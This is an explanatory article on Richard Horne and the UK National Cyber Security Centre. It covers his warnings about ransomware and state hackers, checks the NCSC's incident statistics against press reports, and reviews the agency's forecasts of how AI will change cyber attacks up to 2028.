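# Richard Horne and the UK National Cyber Security Centre on AI and cyber threats

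## Richard Horne, the NCSC and the December 2024 warning

Richard Horne has been chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) since October 2024. The NCSC is the UK's technical authority on cyber security and part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The chief executive sets the NCSC's direction and speaks for it in public, most visibly at CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber security conference, and at the launch of the Annual Review, the NCSC's report on threats, incidents and its own work.

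Horne took his doctorate in mathematics at Royal Holloway, University of London, with a thesis called *On Point-Weighted Designs*, and is the first NCSC chief with formal academic training in the field, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency NCSC announces Richard Horne as its next chief executive*. His two permanent predecessors, Ciaran Martin and Lindy Cameron, both studied history at Oxford and rose through the civil service, while Horne came from business. He ran cyber security across the Barclays banking group, which lent him to the Cabinet Office in 2011 to help develop that year's national cyber strategy. He later chaired the cyber security practice at PwC UK, the accountancy and consulting firm. While he was there, PwC reviewed the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, which disrupted hospital care across the country.

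He was hired partly for that background. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, said his experience would help the NCSC push cyber security "up the boardroom agenda", as Computer Weekly reported in *NCSC announces PwC’s Richard Horne as CEO*. Much of what he has said since is aimed at boards.

### What the NCSC can and cannot do

The government set up the NCSC in 2016 by merging several older bodies. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, lists these as GCHQ's information assurance group, a government threat assessment centre, the national computer emergency team and the cyber staff of the centre that protected national infrastructure. The NCSC writes guidance and runs certification schemes. Its analysis team, NCSC Assessment, judges the threat by combining secret intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. Its incident managers help victims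 at the agency's discretion. In a leaflet for organisations under attack, the NCSC says only that it "may be able to" assist, and it puts networks of national significance first.

The NCSC cannot fine a company or order it to fix anything. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018, the UK's only cyber law that reaches across sectors, the NCSC monitors incidents, issues warnings and acts as the contact point for other countries, while sector regulators enforce the rules. The ICO adds that the NCSC has no regulatory function under data protection law either. In telecoms, a joint statement by Ofcom and the NCSC on how they would divide the work described the NCSC as the technical adviser and Ofcom as the regulator. The UK government's *Power to direct regulators* gives a hypothetical case in which a hostile state invades one of the UK's partners and the NCSC assesses that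 the cyber threat to the UK has risen. The Secretary of State has the power to act on that assessment by directing regulators such as Ofgem or the Civil Aviation Authority.

The agency does not make policy either, as The Record's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall* pointed out when NCSC officials publicly asked ministers for more of it. A chief executive who thinks British organisations protect themselves badly must therefore rely mostly on persuasion. His speeches are warnings, and he has a professional reason to make them effective.

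### Terms and scales

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use, and a patch is a software update that fixes one. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no patch exists yet, so even an organisation that installs every update immediately is still exposed. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) notes that some gangs no longer lock the data and only threaten to publish what they stole.

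The NCSC and the police have graded attacks on a common scale of six categories since 2018. The definitions below condense those in the NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023).

| Category | What qualifies | Who leads the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life | Ministers, with the NCSC coordinating the technical side |
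| 2. Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, a large part of the population or the economy | NCSC |
| 3. Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or on wider or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services | NCSC |
| 4. Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or considerable risk to a large one or to wider or local government | NCSC or law enforcement |
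| 5. Moderate | Attack on a small organisation, considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or early signs of activity against a large one or the government | Law enforcement |
| 6. Localised | Attack on an individual, or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation | Local police |

The agency calls incidents in the upper categories "nationally significant incidents". It ranks incidents by actual or threatened harm, regardless of the attacker's skill, so a crude attack that closes a hospital laboratory ranks far above a sophisticated one on a corner shop.

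The agency's analysts use a different scale for forecasts, the probability yardstick, which matches everyday phrases to seven ranges of probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the ranges.

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
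| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts write the phrase without the number because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and "55%" would look more exact than it is. They can separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on how strong the evidence is. An analyst can therefore judge something highly likely but have low confidence in that judgement because the evidence is thin. NCSC Assessment applies the yardstick to every judgement and prediction it makes. Speeches do not have to follow it, and Horne mostly uses ordinary English in public.

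### The speech of 3 December 2024

Horne gave his first major speech two months into the job, at the NCSC's London headquarters, to launch the Annual Review. *NCSC CEO’s speech to mark the launch of the NCSC Annual Review* (Horne, 2024) starts with the UK's dependence on technology. The country has one of the world's most advanced digital economies, and its power, water and public services run on connected systems that are attractive targets. Horne described the result as a "contest for cyberspace" between people who use technology to live and work and people who want to turn that reliance against them.

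Horne's two British examples were both ransomware attacks. In June 2024 criminals hit Synnovis, a company that runs pathology laboratories for the NHS. The attack affected six NHS trusts and disrupted thousands of appointments and procedures. The British Library lost most of its online systems in October 2023. Horne used the two cases to argue that cyber attacks have "human costs" for people such as patients and readers. Synnovis is the stronger example because it was a supplier, so a weakness in one company delayed operations for patients elsewhere.

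He then argued that hostile activity in UK cyberspace had grown in "frequency, sophistication and intensity", citing intelligence that the NCSC sees as part of GCHQ and that outsiders cannot check. He called Russia aggressive and reckless, repeating a minister's words from the week before, and described China as a highly sophisticated actor with growing ambitions. His example for China was a US report that autumn that hackers affiliated with the Chinese state had broken into American telecoms networks. Because telecoms networks connect across borders, the NCSC judged that there was "almost certainly" a threat to UK data from opportunistic collection, and that every sector was exposed, since even unremarkable information can be useful to a spy. On the yardstick, "almost certainly" means a probability of 95% or more, but this applies to the existence of a threat, and Horne did not say that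 anyone had taken British data.

Horne's central point was that there was a "clearly widening gap" between the threat and the country's exposure to it, and the defences in place. He said this had struck him most since taking over. He blamed the shortfall mainly on too few organisations using the guidance and frameworks the NCSC had published since its foundation. He wanted organisations to treat security as an investment rather than a compliance chore, and he wanted a technology market that rewards products built securely from the start. He also asked organisations to prepare for the attacks that get through, which he said was often overlooked.

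Horne also welcomed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would regulate more services and supply chains and strengthen the duty to report incidents. The Bill was still before Parliament nearly two years later, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### Is the gap widening?

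To show that the gap between the threat and the defences is widening, Horne would need measurements of both, and he gave neither. The Annual Review has partial figures for both.

The NCSC received 1,957 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2024, slightly fewer than the 2,005 of the year before. From these, its staff identified 430 incidents that needed their support, up from 371. They rated 89 as nationally significant, up from 62, and put 12 of the 89 at the top end of the scale, three times as many as the year before. Two zero-days, in network equipment from Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, accounted for six of the nationally significant incidents. The agency also received 317 reports of ransomware, managed 20 ransomware incidents and rated 13 as nationally significant.

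These numbers support "intensity" better than "frequency", because total reports did not rise while serious cases rose by about 44%. Even that increase needs careful interpretation, since victims mostly choose whether to come forward, the agency does its own grading, and the tripling to 12 was from about four the year before. The NCSC also sent organisations 542 tailored warnings, more than double the previous year's 258, but that rise may come from better detection as easily as from more attacks. The rise in serious cases continued the following year, when nationally significant incidents more than doubled, Computer Weekly reported.

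The NCSC's press notice for the launch, *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated", cyber chief to warn* (2024), contains a widely circulated figure that is wrong, or at least badly worded. According to the notice, 347 of the 430 incidents, about four in five, involved stolen data. In the Review, the 347 are out of 1,957 reports, which is fewer than one in five.

The figures for defence also improved. Certificates under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme built on five basic technical controls, rose by 20% to 33,836. The number of organisations signed up to the NCSC's free Early Warning service rose by 29% to 11,190. The UK's share of the world's phishing (fraudulent messages and sites that trick people into giving up passwords) was 1% to 2%, down from more than 5% in 2016. The gap between threat and defence can therefore have widened only if the threat grew faster than the defences,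 and certificates and severe incidents have no common unit for comparing their growth. Horne's claim is plausible on the published numbers, but it is an informed impression from someone who also sees classified material, and the Review does not measure the gap.

### Who underestimates the risk?

"We believe the severity of the risk facing the UK is being widely underestimated," Horne told the audience, without saying who was underestimating it. In an unsigned essay in the Review, the NCSC attributed the mistake to "organisations from all sectors". The claim is therefore about what the people who run companies, charities and public bodies believe.

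The NCSC's evidence, however, is about what organisations do, and it comes mainly from the Cyber Essentials certification scheme. The NCSC issued roughly 30,000 certificates in a year and concluded that millions of organisations were leaving themselves open to attacks that are easy to stop. It wrote that most breaches, however the press describes them, use well-known techniques against well-understood weaknesses. About 40% of the smaller organisations that did certify said they were putting the controls in place for the first time, which suggests many had few of them before. But an organisation can apply the same controls without paying for a certificate, so the certificate count overstates the neglect by an unknown amount.

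Horne said that organisations with the scheme's controls are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance, a figure that comes from insurers. It compares organisations that chose the controls with those that did not, and the first group is probably more careful in other ways too. The Review has somewhat better evidence from St James's Place, a wealth manager that asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to obtain the stricter, audited version of the certificate and saw security incidents fall by about 80%. Self-selection is less of a problem here because the whole network acted at one firm's request, although there was no comparison group. Both figures are evidence about whether the controls work, but they don't measure what people without the controls think their risk is.

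The NCSC offered a rival explanation in an essay on the technology market in the same Review. It argued that buyers put price and features ahead of security, that sellers know more about the quality of their products than buyers do, and that some decision-makers believe wider society should carry the risks of insecure technology. An executive with these incentives could estimate the danger correctly and still spend too little, because much of the damage falls on other people. Patients, for example, bore much of the harm from the Synnovis attack. If this is the real problem, more warnings will do little, and the remedy is regulation or liability, neither of which Horne can impose. In the speech he backed new regulation and better market incentives alongside his call to follow the NCSC's advice, but he did not say how much of the shortfall he attributed to misjudged risk and how much to poor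 incentives. A survey comparing what boards expect to lose with what victims actually lose would help to separate the two, but the Review does not include one.

In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee wrote that the government "appears complacent" and that the public lacks a full picture of hostile activity by Russia, China and Iran, as reported by Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. The peers shared Horne's worry that some people fail to see the danger, but they included ministers, whom he had not criticised.

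### A speech without AI

Horne never mentions artificial intelligence in the published text of the speech. The NCSC had published a forecast on the subject that January, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, and the documents released alongside the speech discuss it. In the press notice, the NCSC wrote that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. It also attributed to the Review the observation that AI would strengthen defence more than attack, but no such passage appears in the Review's PDF, where the discussion of the threat focuses on what attackers gain. Horne's signed foreword to the Review refers to AI twice in passing, mentioning "AI-enabled intrusion" and the agency's guidelines for building AI systems securely.

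The Review's unsigned chapters discuss AI more fully. In them, the NCSC judged that AI was almost certain to make the threat more complex, and that publicly available models would make every type of attacker more efficient. Attackers were already taking less time to find machines that had not installed a newly released software update, and the agency expected AI to shorten that time further by identifying those machines more precisely. An organisation that was slow to follow the NCSC's advice in 2024 would then have less time before attackers found its unpatched machines.

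## Warnings about ransomware and hostile states, 2025 to 2026

Horne opened CYBERUK in Manchester on 7 May 2025, while Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods were dealing with suspected ransomware attacks. He said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents since September 2024 and had seen twice as many nationally significant ones as in the same months a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Nationally Significant" Cyber-Attacks Have Doubled, UK’s NCSC Reports* (2025). He called ransomware "probably the most pressing threat" across the UK.

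Horne also said that day that the intelligence services were seeing a "direct connection" between Russian cyber attacks and physical threats to the country, and that Russian agencies often used criminals to carry out sabotage. The Record's *UK spies see ‘direct connection’ between Russian cyberattacks and sabotage plots* (2025) reported the claim alongside a series of incendiary parcels. One went off at a DHL warehouse in Birmingham, another caused a fire in DHL's network in Leipzig, and there was a third incident near Warsaw. Lithuania's chief national security adviser blamed Russian military intelligence, and other Western officials agreed. The article describes parcels and arrests but no hacking. Horne would not give operational details and said only that cyber attacks let an attacker do reconnaissance and choose a physical target. The link to cyber attacks therefore rests on intelligence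 that outsiders cannot inspect.

Computer Weekly's *UK at risk of Russian cyber and physical attacks* reported that Horne expected Russia to use cyber espionage against Ukraine and its supporters to gain an advantage in peace negotiations.

AI was one of several topics in Horne's speech. According to the security company NCC Group's *Reflections from CYBERUK2025* (2025), he compared cyber security to a tennis match in which both players use tools such as AI to improve their game. The comparison gives neither side an advantage, but in a forecast released at the same conference, the NCSC's analysts expected a growing divide between organisations that keep up with AI-enabled threats and those that do not. Horne advised organisations to control what they can and prepare for what they cannot.

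### What Horne asked of boards

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover became another prominent victim in the weeks before the NCSC published its next Annual Review on 14 October 2025. The Review included an open letter from Shirine Khoury-Haq, chief executive of the Co-op, which attackers had hit in April, according to Plexal's *NCSC Annual Review 2025* (2025). Horne urged all business leaders to "take responsibility for their organisation's cyber resilience" and complained that companies had left the subject to technical staff for too long, according to Expert Insights' *UK Sees A 50% YoY Increase In Significant Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025).

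Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, interviewed Horne a week after CYBERUK 2026 for season 2, episode 7 of the FBI podcast *Ahead of the Threat*. Horne said non-executive directors often ask him for one question to raise with their boards, and he tells them to ask how the business would run for four weeks without IT. A company that cannot answer is not ready for ransomware. Working out an answer will show it how bad those weeks would be and probably lead it to spend more on preventing them.

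In the same interview, Horne partly explained why organisations underestimate the risk, a question he had left open in his December 2024 speech. He said most boards would know at once that a shortage of cash is urgent, but many have no such intuition about technology and rely on what others tell them. The four-week question is a sensible remedy for this lack of understanding, because it makes boards consider an abstract risk in terms of wages, orders and deliveries. It would do less for a board that understands the danger but expects customers or suppliers to bear much of the loss.

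Horne has also seen how attacks affect staff. After several large ransomware attacks, he held weekly calls with the victim's chief executive, who often had nobody else to talk to. At CYBERUK 2026 he put Keri Gilder, a chief executive whose company had been attacked, on stage with a speaker from the International Committee of the Red Cross to discuss how organisations can prepare people for that pressure. He said IT staff who signed up for office hours can end up working around the clock for months.

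### Counting the serious attacks

The NCSC helped with about as many incidents in the year to August 2025 as in the year before, but it graded far more of them as serious. The later figures below come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025). The Category 3 row is the difference between the two rows above it.

| | Year to August 2024 | Year to August 2025 | Change |
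|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,957 | 1,727 | −12% |
| Incidents that needed NCSC support | 430 | 429 | almost none |
| Nationally significant incidents | 89 | 204 | +129% |
| Highly significant incidents (Category 2) | 12 | 18 | +50% |
| Significant incidents (Category 3) | 77 | 186 | +142% |

The Review's 18 highly significant incidents are among the 204 in the NCSC's top three categories. All 18 were in Category 2, and there were none in Category 1. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Regulatory Outlook* (2025), wrote of "a further 18", as if they were additional to the 204. Some reports also mixed up the percentages. Expert Insights applied the 50% rise in highly significant incidents to nationally significant incidents, which more than doubled.

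Category 3 therefore accounts for 109 of the 115 additional nationally significant incidents. The share of incidents rated highly significant fell to about 9%, from 13% the year before. Category 3 covers some risks as well as actual damage, so if the NCSC finds a spy inside a ministry's network, the intrusion can qualify before it does any damage.

Reporting is mostly voluntary, so these counts also depend on how willing victims are to come forward. After the widely reported attacks in the spring, other large companies may have called the NCSC more readily, which would raise the number of serious cases even if attackers did nothing different. The NCSC also decides which victims to help, so the near-identical totals of 430 and 429 may partly reflect how many cases its staff can handle. These effects probably don't explain a doubling alone, but the published figures don't show how much they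 contributed. If the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill strengthens the duty to report, the count may well rise again even if the number of attacks does not.

The threshold for "nationally significant" incidents is also uncertain. In May 2025 Infosecurity Magazine described the term in words that match Category 4, which includes attacks on medium-sized organisations, but in October it defined the term as the top three categories. If the NCSC itself used a wider definition in May, the doubling Horne announced then and the rise in the Review measure different things.

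### Whether to pay a ransom

At CYBERUK 2025, Horne supported a Home Office proposal to ban ransom payments by public bodies and by operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power, water and health systems. A year later he said the country should already have reached the point where nobody pays after a destructive attack.

Horne explained to the FBI why he thinks paying a ransom isn't worthwhile. Ransomware gangs usually copy an organisation's data and then encrypt its systems, so they can charge both for keeping the data private and for unlocking the systems. When police in several countries took down the LockBit gang's servers, they found data from companies that had already paid. A decryption key only recovers data, which a victim with protected backups already has. The victim still has to rebuild its systems, which takes weeks or months. To judge whether backups are protected,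 Horne asks whether the organisation's own systems administrator could delete them, because attackers try to gain the administrator's access.

Horne acknowledged that the argument depends on organisations being prepared. An organisation without usable backups may have no other way to get its data back, so a decryption key still has some value to it, even if recovery is slow.

The government decided in July 2025 to go ahead with the ban. Victims outside its scope would have to notify the authorities before paying, so that officials could check for obstacles such as sanctions, according to Slaughter and May's *Ransomware reform*. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, doubted that a partial ban would make the UK a less attractive target. He said in RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025) that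 most gangs choose victims opportunistically and would probably notice only a full ban. By February 2026 the rules were still not final, though Goodwin's *The UK’s Ransomware Strategy* (2026) considered a targeted ban the most likely outcome.

A ban would also not deter attackers who do not want money. Horne expected rising international tension to lead politically motivated hackers to carry out more attacks that resemble ransomware but give victims no option to pay. Leatherman gave the example of an attack on the American company Stryker by a group aligned with Iran.

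### China, Russia and Iran

In April 2026 Horne told the CYBERUK conference in Glasgow that the NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week. The rate had been fairly steady since October, but hostile governments were now behind most of these incidents, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Ransomware and other crime remained the most common risk for organisations, as News Times' *UK must brace itself for rise in state-backed cyberattacks, security chief says* (2026) reported.

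The previous October, a RUSI commentator had said that the attacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover were the year's most disruptive, and that the Russian state had not directed them (RUSI, *Times Radio with John Pienaar*, 2025). On this view, crime was doing the UK more harm than any hostile state, which seems to contradict Horne's statement. Both can be true, because Horne was counting incidents, which the NCSC grades partly by the harm they threaten, while the commentator was comparing disruption that had already happened. State hackers hiding in a water company's network would add to Horne's count but cause hardly any disruption.

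Horne said that most of the serious incidents came "directly or indirectly" from states. "Indirectly" could cover criminals whom a government hires, and perhaps those it tolerates. Under a narrower definition, states might account for less than half of the incidents.

Horne's warnings about China focused mainly on its capability. In 2025 he called it the "pacing threat" in cyber security and said the Communist Party could draw on a "vast ecosystem", because the state can require Chinese companies to share intelligence. In 2026 he said China's intelligence and military agencies showed an "eye-watering level of sophistication" in their cyber operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’*. Pat McFadden, the minister who spoke at the 2025 conference, agreed that China was becoming a cyber superpower but ruled out disengaging from it economically.

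Horne said in remarks published by LBC that Russia was taking techniques from the war in Ukraine and using them against other states it considers hostile. Computer Weekly connected this with "hybrid" attacks on the UK and Europe, which combine physical and cyber disruption. Horne's remarks extend his 2025 claim about sabotage.

His claim about Iran was the most specific of the three, and the only one he expressed in the terms of the probability yardstick. He said Iran was "almost certainly" using cyber activity to support the repression of people in Britain whom the regime sees as a threat. News Times cited a 2025 statement by MI5, the domestic security service, that the authorities had foiled over 20 plots with links to Iran from 2022 onwards. The plots make Horne's claim more plausible, but they do not show how much hacking contributed.

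Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google's threat intelligence group, told Infosecurity Magazine that the three states are hard to compare because they pursue such different strategic goals in the UK.

At RUSI's Annual Security Lecture on 17 June 2026, Horne said that between June 2025 and May 2026 the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting organisations in the UK's critical national infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem", according to Professional Security's *RUSI Annual Security Lecture 2026* (2026). He said that 75% of these were "believed to be linked to state actors". Particle.news' *UK Critical Infrastructure Hit by 200 State-Linked Cyber Incidents, NCSC Warns* (2026) wrongly gave the period as January to May 2026, which would more than double the monthly rate.

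The total covers a different group from the nationally significant incidents, although the numbers are close, since four a week comes to 208 a year. Horne selected the infrastructure incidents by the victim's sector, and "supporting ecosystem" widens the group beyond the infrastructure operators. His wording was also more cautious than The Record's headline, *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026), since a believed link is weaker than responsibility. As part of GCHQ, the NCSC is probably better at finding foreign states' hackers than ordinary criminals, which would raise the states' share. Reuters' *UK says three-quarters of cyberattacks on critical systems are linked* (2026) pointed out that China, Russia and Iran have all denied earlier British accusations.

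Horne interpreted the figure to mean that the UK is already in the early stages of future conflicts. "To some degree, at least, we are fighting them today," he said, in remarks that Brian Sims reported in *Security Matters* alongside an NCSC forecast about AI and ageing infrastructure. An intruder who gains access to a power or water network in peacetime could use that access for sabotage in a war. At CYBERUK he had warned that attackers could target the UK "at scale" if it became involved in an international conflict, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

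### Advice, regulation and liability

Horne told the RUSI audience that the task fell to "every board member and every executive, in every organisation". The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, and other ministers had taken the same approach in October 2025, when they wrote to the heads of the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, asking them to improve their defences. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) argued that without stronger regulation, incentives and enforcement, such letters would achieve little and many companies would go on treating security as a cost. *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review* (2025) also pointed to wider uncertainty about whether the UK's strategy was working fast enough.

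NCSC officials have given good reasons to doubt that persuasion is enough. According to NCC Group, Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, told CYBERUK 2025 that companies gain too little in the market from making their products secure. He expected the industry to behave over the next 40 years as it has so far unless it had clear incentives to change. In June 2025 an outside analyst told The Record that the NCSC seemed "somewhat frustrated" by companies that could make more secure technology but did not.

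Horne shares this view of the technology. In an interview covered by ThreatBeat's *UK cyber chief urges persistence, partnership in digital defense*, he said many attacks use zero-days that "frankly shouldn't be there". At the RSAC Conference in San Francisco in March 2026, he spoke of a "fundamental issue with the quality of technology we use", according to Security on Screen's *NCSC: Seize ‘disruptive’ vibe coding opportunity to make software more secure*. Poor-quality technology limits what his appeals to boards can achieve, because boards cannot repair a supplier's code, though they can pay for backups and faster patching.

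So far the government has mostly relied on voluntary measures for suppliers too. Crowell & Moring's *AI and cybersecurity under the spotlight* describes the government's code of practice for software vendors, which has 14 principles. In April 2026 the security minister announced a Cyber Resilience Pledge, in which companies publicly promise to make security a board responsibility, join the NCSC's Early Warning service and require Cyber Essentials certificates from their suppliers. According to the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), signatories would be listed online as examples of good practice. The supplier requirement is probably the most useful part, because a supplier that ignores the NCSC's advice may still listen to a large customer.

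David Koh, who heads Singapore's Cybersecurity Agency, said at CYBERUK 2025 that laws are necessary but that regulated firms often "meet the baseline and don't go beyond". He wanted voluntary schemes alongside the law to help better companies stand out. A Japanese official at the conference described one such scheme, a security label for connected devices. The government promotes the label through its purchasing rules, so manufacturers that want government contracts have a commercial reason to earn it.

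The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had not reached Parliament when Chatham House published its comment, more than a year after the government announced the bill. The government introduced it in the Commons on 12 November 2025, and it was still before Parliament a year later. It would extend the regulation of services and supply chains, giving legal force to some of what Horne has been asking for.

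Making vendors liable for damage caused by their careless code would give them a reason to fix it before selling it, whether or not their customers understood the risk. However, the law would need to define carelessness, since nearly all software has flaws, and vendors would probably pass some of the cost on to buyers. Neither the code of practice nor the pledge creates such a liability. Meanwhile, ministers have kept writing to companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2026), announced another open letter to business leaders in its May 2026 newsletter, this time about AI.

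## The NCSC's forecasts of how AI will change cyber attacks

The NCSC's formal forecasts about AI come from its analysis team, NCSC Assessment, not from Horne. The team has published three, in January 2024 (before Horne joined), May 2025 and November 2026. Its analysts use phrases from the probability yardstick to state how likely their judgements are, which makes the forecasts easier to check than Horne's speeches.

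In January 2024, the NCSC forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It expected AI to help most with social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access. A language model can write a convincing message without the spelling mistakes that often give phishing away. The NCSC expected AI to help much less with finding flaws and writing malicious software. This work would still depend on human experts, and any limited gain would go to attackers who were already capable. AI would help least with moving between machines inside a network after a break-in, with minimal gains for states and organised criminals and none for novices. The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI during the period.

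### The forecast of May 2025

Tech Monitor reported that Pat McFadden, the minister at CYBERUK, launched the second forecast on 7 May 2025 and described it as a declassified intelligence assessment. The table summarises the main judgements in the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* and adds the yardstick's ranges.

| Judgement for the period to 2027 | Phrase | Approximate probability |
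|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, so threats become more frequent and intense | Almost certainly | 95% to just under 100% |
| A "digital divide" separates systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats from a large share that do not | Almost certainly | 95% to just under 100% |
| The most significant development is AI that helps attackers find and exploit flaws | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
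| Attacks grow through better versions of existing techniques, not through new kinds of attack | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| AI-enabled tools spread to a wider range of states and other attackers | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Technical surprise | Likely | 55% to 75% |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
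| Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |

The analysts rated fully automated attacks "unlikely", which means a chance of between one in four and about one in three. The last row gives at most a 5% chance that everyone gets AI for defence, so there is at least a 95% chance of a digital divide in which some go without.

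The judgement about critical systems is conditional, and the NCSC gave no probability for the condition, so a reader has to estimate it to get an overall probability. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that defences will lag, and assumes that critical systems will otherwise become no more vulnerable. The overall probability is then 0.8 times 40% to 50%, or 32% to just under 40%.

Since January 2024, the analysts had come to expect AI's most important effects to involve software flaws rather than phishing. They had also dropped their assumption that there would be no breakthrough, and warned that technical surprise was likely. That warning is honest but nearly impossible to prove wrong, because they did not define what would count as a surprise.

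### Why slow patching becomes more dangerous

When a software maker discloses a flaw and releases a patch, attackers learn about the flaw too and can target any system without the patch. The NCSC wrote that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. If a company takes 21 days to install a patch and attackers need seven days to start using the flaw, the company is exposed for 14 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 20 days.

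The analysts thought this was highly likely to increase the threat to critical national infrastructure and its suppliers. They were most concerned about poorly secured operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as switches, valves and production lines.

For zero-days, which have no patch yet, the analysts expected AI to help mainly attackers skilled enough to adapt a model or build their own. These are the "advanced" attackers in the judgement about critical systems.

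Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers find them, but the NCSC did not expect all defenders to have it. Its press notice described the resulting divide as between organisations, while its assessment describes a divide between systems. The assessment's description is more useful because a single organisation can have systems on both sides. A hospital, for example, can keep its email servers fully up to date and still run a scanner whose manufacturer stopped issuing patches years ago.

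### The forecasts to 2028

The NCSC's successor paper, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028. The Annual Review that Horne launched on 3 November 2026 contains forecasts for the same period, and press reports differ in how likely they make the forecast events sound.

The most prominent forecast is that, by 2028, a ransomware attack on the UK's critical national infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware. Martin (2026), in The Record's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the NCSC called this "highly likely", or 80% to 90%. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, and Poireault (2026), in *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, give the same term. In *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), carried by ABC News,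 the Associated Press wrote that the UK would "likely" face AI attacks on its infrastructure, which on the yardstick would mean only 55% to 75%. But AP's wording also covers attacks without ransomware, so the event it describes cannot be less probable than the NCSC's narrower one. "Highly likely" is therefore the better term for the forecast, and AP was probably using "likely" in its everyday sense.

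Other versions of the forecast left out the probability. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) did so, as did the headline of the NCSC's own *Cyber chief* press notice, which describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The NCSC's forecast left a 10% to 20% chance of no such attack.

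The NCSC also judged it "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states would "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals" by 2028, as Constantin quotes it. The Record and AP both reported this as something China and Russia will do. The Review names China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and judges it highly likely that China intends to do so. In the Review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

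A third forecast to 2028 dates from June 2026, when Horne lectured at RUSI. Attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* and Computer Weekly. It seems odd that this simple use of AI gets a lower probability than AI-powered malware, but the words "at scale" may explain it, because a single attack would fulfil the ransomware forecast. How easily the ransomware forecast is fulfilled also depends on what counts as AI-powered malware. A loose definition would include ordinary ransomware that criminals asked a model to write, whereas a strict one might require the malware to use a model while it runs.

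### AI-assisted attacks since September 2026

In a post on 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote the post with an incident handler and a data scientist. Martin (2026) reported their findings in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out many steps of an attack themselves. Security companies designed these frameworks for authorised tests of their customers' defences. Combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, they work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most common framework. But according to the paper, none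 of the weaknesses were new and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later frameworks could be stealthier.

This fits three of the 2025 judgements well. AI made parts of intrusions more efficient, it did so through existing techniques, and both criminals and states gained access to the tools. The NCSC had also rated it almost certain that most groups would repurpose commercial and open models instead of building their own.

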